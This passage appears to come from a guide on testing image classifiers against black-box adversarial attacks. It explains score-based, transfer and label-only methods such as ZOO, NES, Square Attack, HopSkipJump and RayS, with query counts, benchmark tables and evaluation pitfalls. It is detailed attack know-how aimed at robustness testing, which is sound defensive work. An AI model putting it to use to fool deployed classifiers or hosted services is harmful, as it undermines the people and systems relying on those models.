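The most direct estimate is a finite difference: raise one pixel value slightly, lower it by the same amount, and compare the two margins. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on this formula:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{S(x + h e_i) - S(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 at the $i$-th value and 0 everywhere else, and $h$ is the size of the change, 0.0001 in their experiments. Suppose raising one red value by $h$ moves the margin from −0.45 to −0.44998, and lowering it by $h$ moves the margin to −0.45002. The difference of 0.00004, divided by 0.0002, gives a derivative of 0.2. Raising that red value by the full 8/255 would then add about 0.006 to the margin.

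Estimating the gradient this way takes two queries for each input value. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 values, so one estimate of the whole gradient takes 301,056 queries. At 10 milliseconds per query that is about 50 minutes, and an attack that follows the gradient may need hundreds of estimates. A white-box tester gets a more accurate gradient from one forward and one backward pass through the network.

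ZOO therefore measures only part of the gradient at a time. It picks 128 values at random, uses 256 queries to estimate their derivatives, updates those values and picks again. For large images, it also searches for a coarse perturbation, such as one of 32 × 32 pixels, and enlarges it to the size of the image. For the Inception-v3 network, which takes 299 × 299 images, this reduces the search from 268,203 values to 3,072.

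A coarse grid may not contain an adversarial example. When Chen and colleagues tried to make the network assign one particular wrong label to a picture of a bagel, the 32 × 32 search failed. The failed perturbation still showed which regions of the picture mattered, so they moved to a 64 × 64 grid and sampled those regions more often. They report that, with these shortcuts, ZOO was about as effective as one of the strongest white-box attacks of 2017, though much slower.

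They also found it essential to take the logarithm of each probability before computing the margin. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits, so this recovers the logit margin from a model that returns only probabilities. For the earlier cat photograph, the logit margin is log 0.25 − log 0.70 = −1.03.

The logarithm helps even in the earlier case, where the network is so confident that its top probability rounds to exactly 1. When the leading logit's advantage falls from 25 to 20, the runner-up's probability rises from about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A 32-bit number can store both values, and their logarithms differ clearly. But a service that rounds its scores to two decimals returns 0 in both cases, so no formula can recover the difference.

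Rounding the input causes a similar problem. The remote wrapper sketched earlier converts pixels to whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a change of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one step. Both altered images round back to the original, so the estimated derivative is zero. The tester could set $h$ to a full step, 1/255, but the approximation error would be roughly 1,500 times larger because it grows with the square of $h$.

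Finite differences take two queries per input value, so the method suits inputs with few values. Estimating the full gradient of a fraud detector with 20 numeric inputs takes 40 queries. Rauber and colleagues likewise recommend that a Foolbox attack that computes gradients numerically be used only when the input has few dimensions. If the fraud detector is a random forest, however, the estimate will usually be zero, because a tiny change in an input rarely crosses any of the thresholds at which the trees' outputs change.

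### Estimating the gradient from random directions

An attack can also change all the values at once, in a random pattern, and see whether the margin rises or falls. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimate the gradient this way. Their method is usually called NES, after the natural evolution strategies from which it comes. With $m$ pairs of queries, the estimate is

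$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\sigma m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[S(x+\sigma u_i) - S(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

Each $u_i$ is an array of random numbers from a normal distribution, one per pixel value, and σ is a small constant. A pattern gets a positive weight in the sum if adding it raises the margin and subtracting it lowers the margin, and a negative weight if the reverse happens. The attack then moves every pixel value a small step in the direction the sum indicates, clips the result to the budget and starts again. Fifty pairs require 100 queries, whatever the size of the image.

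The saving comes at a large cost in accuracy. A standard measure of agreement between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the margin is nearly linear over such small changes, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about

$$\cos\theta \approx \sqrt{\frac{m}{m+d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For 50 pairs and 150,528 values this is 0.018, an angle of about 89 degrees. Many L∞ attacks use only the sign of each derivative. If all the derivatives were of equal size, the estimate would get about 50.7% of the signs right, compared with 50% from tossing a coin. Raising the cosine to 0.5 would take about 50,000 pairs, or 100,000 queries.

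Such a poor gradient estimate is still useful because its errors are random. Over many steps the errors partly cancel, while the small correct part adds up as long as the gradient changes slowly. According to Zheng and colleagues, a later attack called Bandits improves its estimates with prior knowledge from earlier steps and from the image data. Successive gradients tend to be similar, as do the derivatives of neighbouring pixels, so the attack does not need to estimate every derivative from scratch at each step.

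Ilyas and colleagues also note that real services often return less than the full list of scores. They developed versions of their attack for services that return only part of the list and for services that return only a label.

### Random search

Random search uses no gradient. It proposes a change to the input, queries the model once or twice, and keeps the change only if the margin has risen.

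SimBA, which Guo and colleagues published in 2019, is one of the simplest versions. It starts with a fixed set of mutually perpendicular directions, such as single pixel values or wave patterns of different frequencies. It picks one at random, adds a small amount of it to the image and queries the model. If the margin has not risen, it tries subtracting the same amount instead. The attack uses each direction only once, with at most two queries.

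Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, identify two weaknesses in this design. Each step makes only a small change, and because the directions are perpendicular, no later step can undo a poor one. Their own attack makes much larger changes and can overwrite them. For an L∞ budget it works as follows:

1. **Start.** Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift the red, green and blue values by +ε or −ε, with a random sign for each colour.
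2. **Choose a square.** Take the current side length from a fixed schedule and place the square at random, anywhere it fits.
3. **Recolour it.** Pick a random sign for each colour and set the perturbation to +ε or −ε throughout the square. Clip any value that leaves the valid range.
4. **Query the model.** Keep the new square if the margin has risen, and restore the previous image if it has not.
5. **Repeat** until the predicted class is wrong or the query budget runs out.

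With ε = 8/255, a red value of 120 is always either 112 or 128 during the attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose these extremes because successful L∞ perturbations usually shift almost every value by the full amount. The attack therefore uses nearly the whole perturbation budget from its first query, and only searches for which values to raise and which to lower.

The squares shrink as the attack proceeds, much as a gradient method reduces its step size. The initial squares cover 5% of the image. With 10,000 queries available, the area halves at eight fixed points. For a 224 × 224 image, the schedule gives these sizes:

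| From iteration | Share of the image | Side of the square in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
| 4,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

Squares suit convolutional networks, whose early layers slide small square filters across the image. A compact patch of one colour completely covers more filter positions than the same number of scattered pixels. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images with a ResNet-50. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and using one sign per colour channel across each square reduced it to 73. Starting from random values instead of stripes raised the average to 91 and the median from 11 to 26.

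The main experiment used three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each attack had an L∞ limit of ε = 0.05 and a maximum of 10,000 queries per image. SignHunter, the closest competitor, guesses the signs of the gradient by flipping them in groups. The table gives success rates, followed by the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
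|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 96.6%, 957 | 98.6%, 727 | 98.0%, 394 |
| SignHunter | 99.0%, 471 | 99.9%, 129 | 99.7%, 95 |
| Square Attack | 99.7%, 197 | 100.0%, 73 | 100.0%, 31 |

Square Attack needed a median of one query on VGG-16, so the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. None of these networks had been trained to resist attacks.

An L2 budget limits the total length of the perturbation, so the values cannot all change independently. Square Attack picks two square windows, removes the perturbation from one and adds the freed length to the other. Against Inception-v3 with an L2 budget of 5, it failed on 7.1% of images, while SimBA failed on 35.5%.

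Average query counts can mislead because they cover only successful attacks. In that comparison, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries on Inception-v3 and SimBA 651. Square Attack's average was higher because it included many difficult images that SimBA never broke. On the images that all the compared attacks broke, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647. Query counts are comparable only over the same images or together with the success rates.

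Random search is practical for testing models from many frameworks. It only compares margins, so it does not need smooth scores, and its large steps can cross the thresholds in a decision tree. Rounding to whole pixel values also leaves the steps unchanged if the budget is a whole number of pixel levels. The commonly used ε = 0.05 is 12.75 levels on the 0–255 scale, which rounds up to 13 and slightly exceeds the budget.

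Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant of their attack approaches a point where the gradient is zero, under the simplifying assumptions that the function is smooth and the perturbation has no limits. Such a point need not be an adversarial example, so a failed run is still inconclusive.

### Borrowing a gradient from a substitute model

A tester who has a similar model can differentiate that model instead. This substitute may be a public network trained for the same task, or the tester can train one by sending inputs to the target model and using its answers as training labels. Chen and colleagues noted in 2017 that attacks through trained substitutes had succeeded only on small networks for handwritten digits and hardly scaled to ImageNet. Testers can now download public ImageNet networks instead of training a substitute for that task, but a tester of a private fraud detector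 usually has no such model to download.

The basic transfer attack, I-FGSM, repeats one step on the substitute:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

Here $L$ is the substitute's loss for the true label $y$, α is a small step size, and clipping keeps the image within the budget. The attack needs no queries to the target until the tester checks the result. However, it tends to exploit peculiarities of the substitute that the target does not share.

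Later methods try to make the perturbation less specific to the substitute. DI2-FGSM (2019) randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. The Bayesian attack fine-tunes the substitute and draws many slightly different versions of its weights, so the perturbation has to work on all of them. The figures below, from the BlackboxBench leaderboard, show how much this helps. They come from one set of CIFAR-10 results, apparently with ResNet-50 as the substitute, since nearly every attack in the set fools that network every time.

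| Attack | WideResNet | PyramidNet | WideResNet trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 29.9% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| DI2-FGSM | 60.1% | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| Bayesian attack | 98.0% | 64.4% | 5.1% |

Better methods hardly help in the last column, where the target's training included adversarial examples and the substitute's did not. Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet. For one attack, the best substitute for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was an adversarially trained network with a quite different design, while an ordinary ResNet-50 did worse. They also found that similar designs did not reliably predict transfer between ordinary networks. A low success rate from a transfer attack may therefore reflect the choice of substitute more than the robustness of the target.

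### Combining a substitute with queries

A substitute can also guide an attack that queries the target. If the substitute's gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the target's gradient, random directions would need about 1,500 pairs, or 3,000 queries, to reach the same accuracy on a 224 × 224 image, by the formula above. Computing the substitute's gradient takes no queries to the target, and two queries then show whether moving along it raises or lowers the margin.

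Several attacks use this idea. PRGF still samples random directions but biases them towards the substitute's gradient. BASES attacks a weighted group of substitutes at once and adjusts the weights according to the target's response. With ten substitutes, it would search over ten weights instead of 150,528 pixel values. However, the target's weaknesses may lie outside the region that the substitutes can reach.

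A wrapper makes such combinations easy to build. The 2017 version of Foolbox included a `CompositeModel`, which joins the predictions of one model to the gradients of another. Rauber and colleagues intended it both for transfer attacks and for gradient-based attacks on models that have no useful gradient. In the style of the earlier sketches, it could look like this:

```python
class CompositeModel:
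    def __init__(self, target, substitute):
        self.target = target
        self.substitute = substitute

    def __call__(self, x):
        return self.target(x)              # scores from the tested model

    def gradient(self, x, label):
        return self.substitute.gradient(x, label)   # tester's own model
```

A composite model combines the target's predictions and a substitute's gradients in one model that the attack code can use. The target could be a scikit-learn forest or a remote service, and the substitute a PyTorch network whose wrapper has an additional `gradient` method. Foolbox's version of the fast gradient sign method, for example, computes one gradient and then looks for the smallest step along its signs that produces an error. Here the substitute would provide the direction, and the target's predictions would determine the step size.

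Both models have to accept the same images and return the classes in the same order. Each wrapper handles its own resizing and normalisation. If the class order differs, the attack uses the gradient for the wrong class and loses useful guidance without raising an error. Checking that both models label a few ordinary images correctly will usually reveal the mismatch.

### How BlackboxBench compares the attacks

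Papers on black-box attacks use different models, budgets and code, which makes their figures hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues therefore reimplemented 59 attacks from 2017 to 2023 for BlackboxBench: 16 that use scores, 13 that use labels and 30 that rely on transfer. They ran the attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models in 14,950 evaluations, each applying one attack to one model under one setting.

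For query-based attacks on ImageNet, the benchmark uses 1,000 images, one from each class. The perturbation limits are 0.03 in L∞ and 3 in L2. Untargeted attacks can use up to 10,000 queries per image. Targeted attacks can use up to 100,000, because most targeted attacks would not produce any adversarial examples with only 10,000. The benchmark reports the attack success rate, as well as the average and median number of queries over successful attacks.

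All query-based attacks in the benchmark run through the same four blocks of code:

| Block | What it does | In Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | Chooses the starting image | Adds random stripes |
| Query | Sends the current image to the target | Reads the scores |
| Perturbation generation | Proposes the next change | Recolours a random square |
| Acceptance check | Decides whether to keep the change | Keeps it if the margin has risen |

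The new part of an attack is usually in the third block, so the shared code removes many accidental differences between implementations. It also lets a tester combine parts of different attacks. Label-only attacks use the same four blocks but start from an image that the model already gets wrong.

The best score-based attacks also used a substitute model. MCG came first in both untargeted and targeted tests, with PRGF close behind. MCG trains a perturbation generator on substitute models and adapts it to each image. It then passes the generator's output to an ordinary query-based attack and updates the substitute with the target model's outputs. Among attacks without a substitute, Square Attack was the best random search and SignHunter the best gradient estimator. Zheng and colleagues found that most methods before 2022 improved either success or query efficiency, while newer methods that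 combine a substitute with queries improved both.

The perturbation budget often mattered more than the choice of attack. At 1/255 in L∞, no score-based attack succeeded on more than 31% of images. At 32/255, NES reached 79% and all the others reached 100%. The ranking of the attacks changed little when Zheng and colleagues repeated the tests on five random sets of 1,000 images. However, individual images varied widely in how hard they were to attack, and some resisted nearly every attack or required very many queries. Zheng and colleagues link this variation to the images' distance from the boundaries between classes.

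Substitute-assisted attacks do better than the others only when they have a good substitute. BlackboxBench's substitutes and targets are trained on the same public datasets, which favours these attacks, and a tester of a private model may not be able to reproduce that condition. Andriushchenko and colleagues also note that query counts leave out the computation needed to train a substitute, which is considerable for ImageNet.

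The benchmark's averages for pure transfer attacks should also be read with care, because the targets include the substitute models. The best combination on ImageNet averaged a 78.5% success rate over 17 models, including the five it used as substitutes. If it fooled those five every time, its average on the other twelve was about 70%.

### Newer results

*TransferBench* (2025) examines how much queries to the target add when an attack already has several substitutes. It covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with varied pairs of substitutes and targets, including targets trained to resist attack. Earlier papers had claimed high success rates after refining a transfer attack with a few queries. In these more demanding tests, the refinement brought little or no benefit over methods that made no such queries.

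This is consistent with BlackboxBench, which compared substitute-assisted attacks with attacks that only query, whereas *TransferBench* compared them with attacks that only transfer. Together the results suggest that much of the advantage comes from the substitutes rather than the queries. If so, a tester with good substitutes should run a plain transfer attack first and use queries on the images for which it fails.

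Testers without a substitute model can use RIBA, an attack that Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) propose in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*. RIBA keeps a probability distribution over perturbations, draws one, queries the target and stores the resulting margin. A very small neural network learns to predict the margin from the perturbation, and the attack uses that network's gradients to improve the distribution. After each query, RIBA updates the network 40 times and the distribution 120 times. The network is in effect a substitute model for a single image, and RIBA uses more computation to make fewer queries.

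Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with SimBA and Square Attack, allowing up to 10,000 queries per image. The L∞ budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. Each cell lists the success rate, then the average and median number of queries.

| Target | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 99.8%, 233, 116 | 100%, 147, 67 | 100%, 107, 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 84.8%, 1,567, 1,021 | 99.6%, 221, 31 | 99.2%, 239, 66 |
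| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 80.4%, 1,154, 690 | 99.9%, 204, 102 | 100%, 311, 79 |

RIBA clearly wins on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet results are mixed. On ViT-B/16, its median query count is lower than Square Attack's but its average is higher, so it is faster on a typical image and slower on difficult ones. The pattern is reversed on Inception-v3. Square Attack succeeds on most images almost immediately, but on the 5% of images hardest for each attack, it averaged 2,779 queries and RIBA averaged 2,069.

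ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches. Krone and colleagues suspect that Square Attack's striped start works less well on this model because it was designed for convolutional networks, which slide filters over the image. Seven years after its publication, Square Attack is still competitive on ordinary networks, but its query counts may not carry over to newer designs.

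The choice of score mattered more than any other setting Krone and colleagues varied. Using log-probabilities in the margin, as ZOO does, reduced RIBA's average number of queries from 579 to 107 on a sample of CIFAR-10 images.

RIBA can also send several perturbations of the same image in one batch. Batches of 64 cut the average number of calls to the model from 107 to 13, but those 13 calls contained about 830 images. Batching therefore reduces waiting time but raises the bill if a service charges per image. NES can also use batches, because its 50 pairs do not depend on one another. Square Attack needs the result of each query before it can select which image to alter next.

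Success rates near 100% are for networks without special defences. Against a network from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, using an average of 1,117 queries per success.

Remote services can also be harder to attack. Earlier papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025) found that attacks run directly on cloud services were less effective than those papers suggested, and attributes the gap to several common mistakes in earlier evaluations. Query counts from a local copy of a network are therefore a poor basis for planning a test of a hosted one, even when both return scores in the same format.

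## Attacks that use only the predicted label

Many hosted models return a class name and nothing else. A label-only attack therefore learns one thing from each query, namely whether the altered input still gets its original label. In terms of the margin $S$, it sees only the sign:

$$\varphi(x') = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S(x') > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Far from the boundary between two classes, this sign is constant, so small changes to the earlier cat photograph give the attacker no information. Chen and Gu (2020) point out in *RayS* that an attacker who sees only labels can get information only near the decision boundary, where a tiny change can flip the label. On the boundary itself, about half of all small random changes give a wrong label and half give "cat", so every answer is informative.

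Label-only attacks start from an input that the model already misclassifies, however little it resembles the original, and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The perturbation starts large and shrinks. The attack succeeds once the size of the perturbation falls within the budget ε. If it never does, the tester still has an upper bound on the smallest perturbation that fools the model.

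### The Boundary Attack

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced this approach with the Boundary Attack, built for large image networks. The attack starts from random noise or, if targeted, from an image of the target class. Each round, it makes a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original image the same. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the original and queries again. It undoes any move that restores the correct label. Near a flat stretch of the decision boundary, about half of the sideways moves should keep the label wrong, so the attack shortens these moves when the share falls well below half.

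On ResNet-50, the attack's final perturbations were about as small as those of the best gradient-based attacks of the time. But it used an average of 1.2 million queries per image, whereas DeepFool, a white-box attack, needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations. Brendel and colleagues note that the attack needs far fewer queries to make the change too small to see than to converge fully. Even so, it wastes queries, because each rejected move uses a query and contributes nothing to the next move.

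### HopSkipJump step by step

HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, also uses the moves that restore the correct label, because they show which directions to avoid. An untargeted attack starts by blending the original with random noise, increasing the share of noise until the label changes. A targeted attack starts from any image of the target class.

The attack then finds the boundary by binary search. It queries the midpoint between the original and the misclassified image. The midpoint replaces the misclassified end if it is also misclassified, and the correct end otherwise, so each query halves the gap. For L2, the search stops when the gap is $d^{-3/2}$ of its initial length, which takes 26 queries for a 224 × 224 colour image. The L∞ version clips pixel values towards the original instead of blending the two images, and it takes 35 queries because its threshold is stricter.

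From this boundary point $x_t$, the attack sends $B$ probes. Each probe adds a random direction $u_b$ of length 1, scaled by a small number δ. The estimate of the direction in which the margin rises fastest is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big[\varphi(x_t+\delta u_b)-\bar{\varphi}\big]\,u_b$$

where $\bar{\varphi}$ is the average of the $B$ signs. Directions that give a wrong label count positively and the others count negatively. The average corrects for the fact that binary search stops slightly on the wrong side of the boundary. If 60 of 100 probes are misclassified, $\bar{\varphi}$ is 0.2, so those 60 get a weight of 0.8 each and the other 40 get −1.2, and the two groups balance.

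If the point lies exactly on a flat boundary and $B$ is much smaller than $d$, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{2B/(\pi d)}$. With $B = 100$ probes and $d = 150{,}528$ values, this is 0.021. NES, which uses scores, reaches 0.018 with 100 queries because it uses two queries for each direction. A label on the boundary is therefore nearly as useful as a score, and the main disadvantage of having only labels is the extra queries needed to reach the boundary and stay there.

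But rounding can ruin the estimate. Chen and colleagues set δ to the current distance from the original divided by $d$. If that distance is 10 in L2, a probe is about 0.00007 long and changes a typical pixel value by about 0.0000002. When the remote wrapper rounds the pixels to whole levels, nearly all of the probe disappears, and the returned labels barely depend on the probe's direction. The tester has to use much longer probes against such a service and accept a cruder estimate.

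Next, the attack moves along $\hat{g}$, or along the signs of $\hat{g}$ for an L∞ attack. The first step it tries in iteration $t$ has length

$$\xi_t = \frac{\|x_t - x\|}{\sqrt{t}}$$

where $x$ is the original. If the result has the correct label, the attack halves the step and tries again. The move usually leads away from the original, but the next binary search more than makes up for this.

An example in two dimensions shows why. The original is at (0, 0), and the model errs wherever the second coordinate is above 1, so the nearest error is at a distance of 1. The attack starts at the boundary point (2, 1), which is 2.24 from the original, and steps 2.24 at right angles to the boundary, to (2, 3.24). The line from there back to the original meets the boundary at (0.62, 1), only 1.18 from the original. A second round reduces the distance to 1.06. Progress on real images is slower because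 the estimated direction is inexact.

The attack repeats the search, the probes and the step, using 100√t probes in iteration $t$. The square roots of 1 to 10 sum to 22.47, so ten iterations use about 2,250 probes. On a 224 × 224 image, an L2 attack also needs 26 queries for each binary search and at least one to test each step, which brings the total for ten iterations to a little over 2,500 queries. Fifty iterations use about 23,900 probes.

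### What the queries achieve

Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with the Boundary Attack on 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50. The table gives the median L2 distance between the adversarial image and the original after a fixed number of queries.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
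| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A distance of 0.84, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about half a level. After 20,000 queries, the targeted attack's distance is still 13 times as large, because it has to reach one particular class out of 1,000. For comparison, a strong white-box attack averaged a distance of 0.96 on ImageNet when targeted.

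Smaller images need fewer queries. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within an L∞ distance of 8/255 for about 70% of images after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same rate. HopSkipJump also works on models without gradients. Chen and colleagues tested it on a random forest that received each image in pure black and white, and they recommend it as a first check for new defences.

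### RayS searches without estimating a gradient

HopSkipJump suits L2 better than L∞. RayS (Chen and Gu) is for L∞ only. It searches the directions $s$ that assign +1 or −1 to every pixel value for the smallest radius $r$ at which the model misclassifies $x + r s$. As in Square Attack, every value moves by the full amount unless it reaches the end of its range.

RayS first reverses the signs of the whole image at once, then of each half, each quarter and so on. After each reversal it makes a fast check. Suppose the best direction so far causes an error at a radius of 20/255. RayS sends one query at 20/255 along the new direction. If the label is correct, it drops that direction immediately. If the label is wrong, a binary search finds the new, smaller radius, perhaps 14/255. Most directions therefore cost a single query. The attack needs no separate starting image, because at a very large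 radius every pixel value clips to 0 or 1, which usually produces an error in some direction. (The pseudocode in the paper swaps the two branches of the binary search, so anyone implementing it from there needs to switch them back.)

Chen and Gu attacked 1,000 correctly classified images per model, using up to 10,000 queries per image. The L∞ budget was 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average and median number of queries over successful attacks.

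| Target | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 99.7%, 1,022, 714 | 99.8%, 793, 344 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 19.9%, 750, 183 | 99.8%, 574, 296 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 23.7%, 652, 362 | 98.9%, 748, 370 |

Square Attack, which uses scores, averaged 73 queries on a ResNet-50 under the same budget. By that rough comparison, attacking with only labels took about eight times as many queries.

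Chen and Gu's ImageNet figures for HopSkipJump are hard to reconcile with those in the original HopSkipJump paper. In that paper, the median L∞ distance on a ResNet-50 was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so at least half of the images were well within 0.05. Chen and Gu found only a fifth within 0.05 after twice as many queries. The images and trained networks were different, but differences in code or settings probably also contributed to such a wide gap.

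Chen and Gu also used up to 40,000 queries per image to test five CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attack. The table gives accuracy in percent. PGD is a white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps, here 100.

| Training method | Clean | Under PGD | Under HopSkipJump | Under RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4 | 50.6 | 76.8 | 54.0 |
| TRADES | 85.4 | 56.3 | 71.6 | 57.3 |
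| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 42.5 |
| Feature scattering | 91.3 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 44.5 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0 | 75.3 | 70.5 | 46.9 |

On the first two models, RayS comes within about 3 points of PGD, while HopSkipJump overstates robust accuracy by 15 to 26 points. On the other three, RayS finds many errors that PGD misses. Chen and Gu suggest this is because PGD increases a loss function that is only a proxy for misclassification, and a higher loss does not always mean the image is closer to the boundary. RayS compares distances to the boundary directly.

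### Newer attacks

RayS is much weaker when the attack has to produce a particular class, because reversing blocks of signs rarely leads to one class among hundreds. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses an example image of the target class to choose the first direction. The direction is +1 for each pixel value that is higher in the example than in the original and −1 for each that is lower. On ImageNet, these directions reached the target class 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions taken from an image of some other class.

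Since most directions still fail, GuidedRay generates many directions by rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise to the example. It tests each with one query, at the same L2 distance from the original as the altered example. When a query returns the target class, GuidedRay uses RayS's search to shrink the radius. The table gives targeted success rates over 1,000 images. Bounce, another recent label-only attack, was the strongest competitor on CIFAR-10 at 5,000 queries.

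| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | CIFAR-10, 5,000 queries | ImageNet, 1,000 queries | ImageNet, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 8.7% | 51.8% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| Bounce | 10.8% | 69.5% | 15.6% | 29.0% |
| RayS | 14.1% | 38.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 31.3% | 81.0% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

The comparison with RayS is a little unfair, since RayS received no example image. The ImageNet budget was also very loose, allowing changes of up to 0.2 (51 of 255 pixel levels), which are normally easy to see. With 30 example images instead of one, GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet after 5,000 queries rose to 77.4%. Against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model its success rate was only 5.7%, although no competitor exceeded 1.3%.

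*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of values to search by using an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs it. The attack estimates the boundary's direction from random probes, as HopSkipJump does, but it changes the compressed numbers. Each probe is more informative because there are fewer values to search. The attack then reconstructs two images, one from the changed numbers and one from the unchanged numbers, and adds the difference between them to the original image. This keeps most of the autoencoder's blurring out of the result.

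Khine and colleagues measure similarity to the original image with SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. In untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, latent geometric chords reached an SSIM of 0.977 after 1,000 queries, against 0.546 for HopSkipJump. In targeted attacks after 5,000 queries, the figures were 0.906 and 0.569. They also use LPIPS, which compares features inside a neural network and equals 0 for identical images. The abstract gives LPIPS values below 0.01 at 5,000 queries, but the paper's table shows 0.010 to 0.019 for untargeted attacks and much higher values for targeted ones.

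The changes are clearly harder to see, but neither measure converts into an L∞ or L2 budget, so these results do not give a robust accuracy at a stated ε. The tester also needs a suitable autoencoder, although one trained on ImageNet worked on photographs of places and faces too. In a targeted attack, if the compressed target image falls outside the target class, the method adjusts it by minimising a classification loss, which the tester cannot compute when the service returns only labels.

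### An attack that never started

All of these methods must first find a misclassified input, and a failure to find one can be mistaken for robustness. In the HEART guide mentioned earlier, which tests ten aerial images in six classes, this search failed for the seven images that came back unchanged. For each of them, the log contains the message "init adv example is not found, returning original image".

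The guide reports that the model classifies eight of the same ten images correctly, so at least five of the seven untouched images must be among them. Computing accuracy on the returned array would therefore give a robust accuracy of at least 50% from images that were never attacked. The guide's settings are enough for its demonstration, which only requires one correctly classified image to become misclassified, but not for measuring robustness.

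The source code for HEART (2024)'s own version of the attack, which extends the one in the guide, shows what the settings control:

| Setting | What it controls | In the failed run | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `init_size` | Random noise images to try as a start | 1 | 100 |
| `init_eval` | Probes in the first iteration | 1 | 100 |
| `max_eval` | Maximum probes in any one iteration | 100 | 10,000 |
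| `max_iter` | Number of iterations | 100 | 50 |

With `init_size=1`, the attack stops if its only noise image gets the same label as the original. It also searched poorly on the three images for which it found a starting point, because with `init_eval=1` the first three iterations use one probe each, too few to compare directions. All 100 iterations use 625 probes, about as many as the first four iterations at the default setting. The guide's later, targeted run sets both values to 100.

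Raising `init_size` may not be enough. Some models give nearly all noise images the same label, so for an image of that class even a hundred tries are likely to fail. Starting from a real image that the model assigns to another class is safer, and the tester can pass one to the attack as `x_adv_init`. This is especially important for a targeted attack, which otherwise depends on the model assigning random noise to the target class. Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* likewise lets the tester supply a starting point or choose a separate attack to find one.

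The README for the original HopSkipJump code, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, warns that the limit on probes applies to each iteration, not to the whole attack. A tester with a fixed query budget should therefore rely on the wrapper's query counter. Setting `max_eval` to 100 while `init_eval` is also 100 stops the number of probes from growing with each iteration.

After the run, the tester should count the failure messages and look for perturbations of exactly zero, which the guide's plots would show as 0.00000. HEART's version also records the number of queries for each image and which queries produced a wrong label. If an image has only a few queries and none produced a wrong label, the attack never started.

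The tester should also exclude images that the model misclassified before the attack. In this code, an untargeted attack succeeds when the label differs from the model's original prediction, so on a misclassified image it may end at the correct label and raise the measured accuracy. The tester should count the remaining images in three groups: those with an adversarial example within ε, those on which the attack ran but stayed outside ε, and those on which it never started. Before reporting a robust accuracy, the tester should rerun the attack on the last group with better starting images.

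## Counting queries, and systems that limit or disturb them

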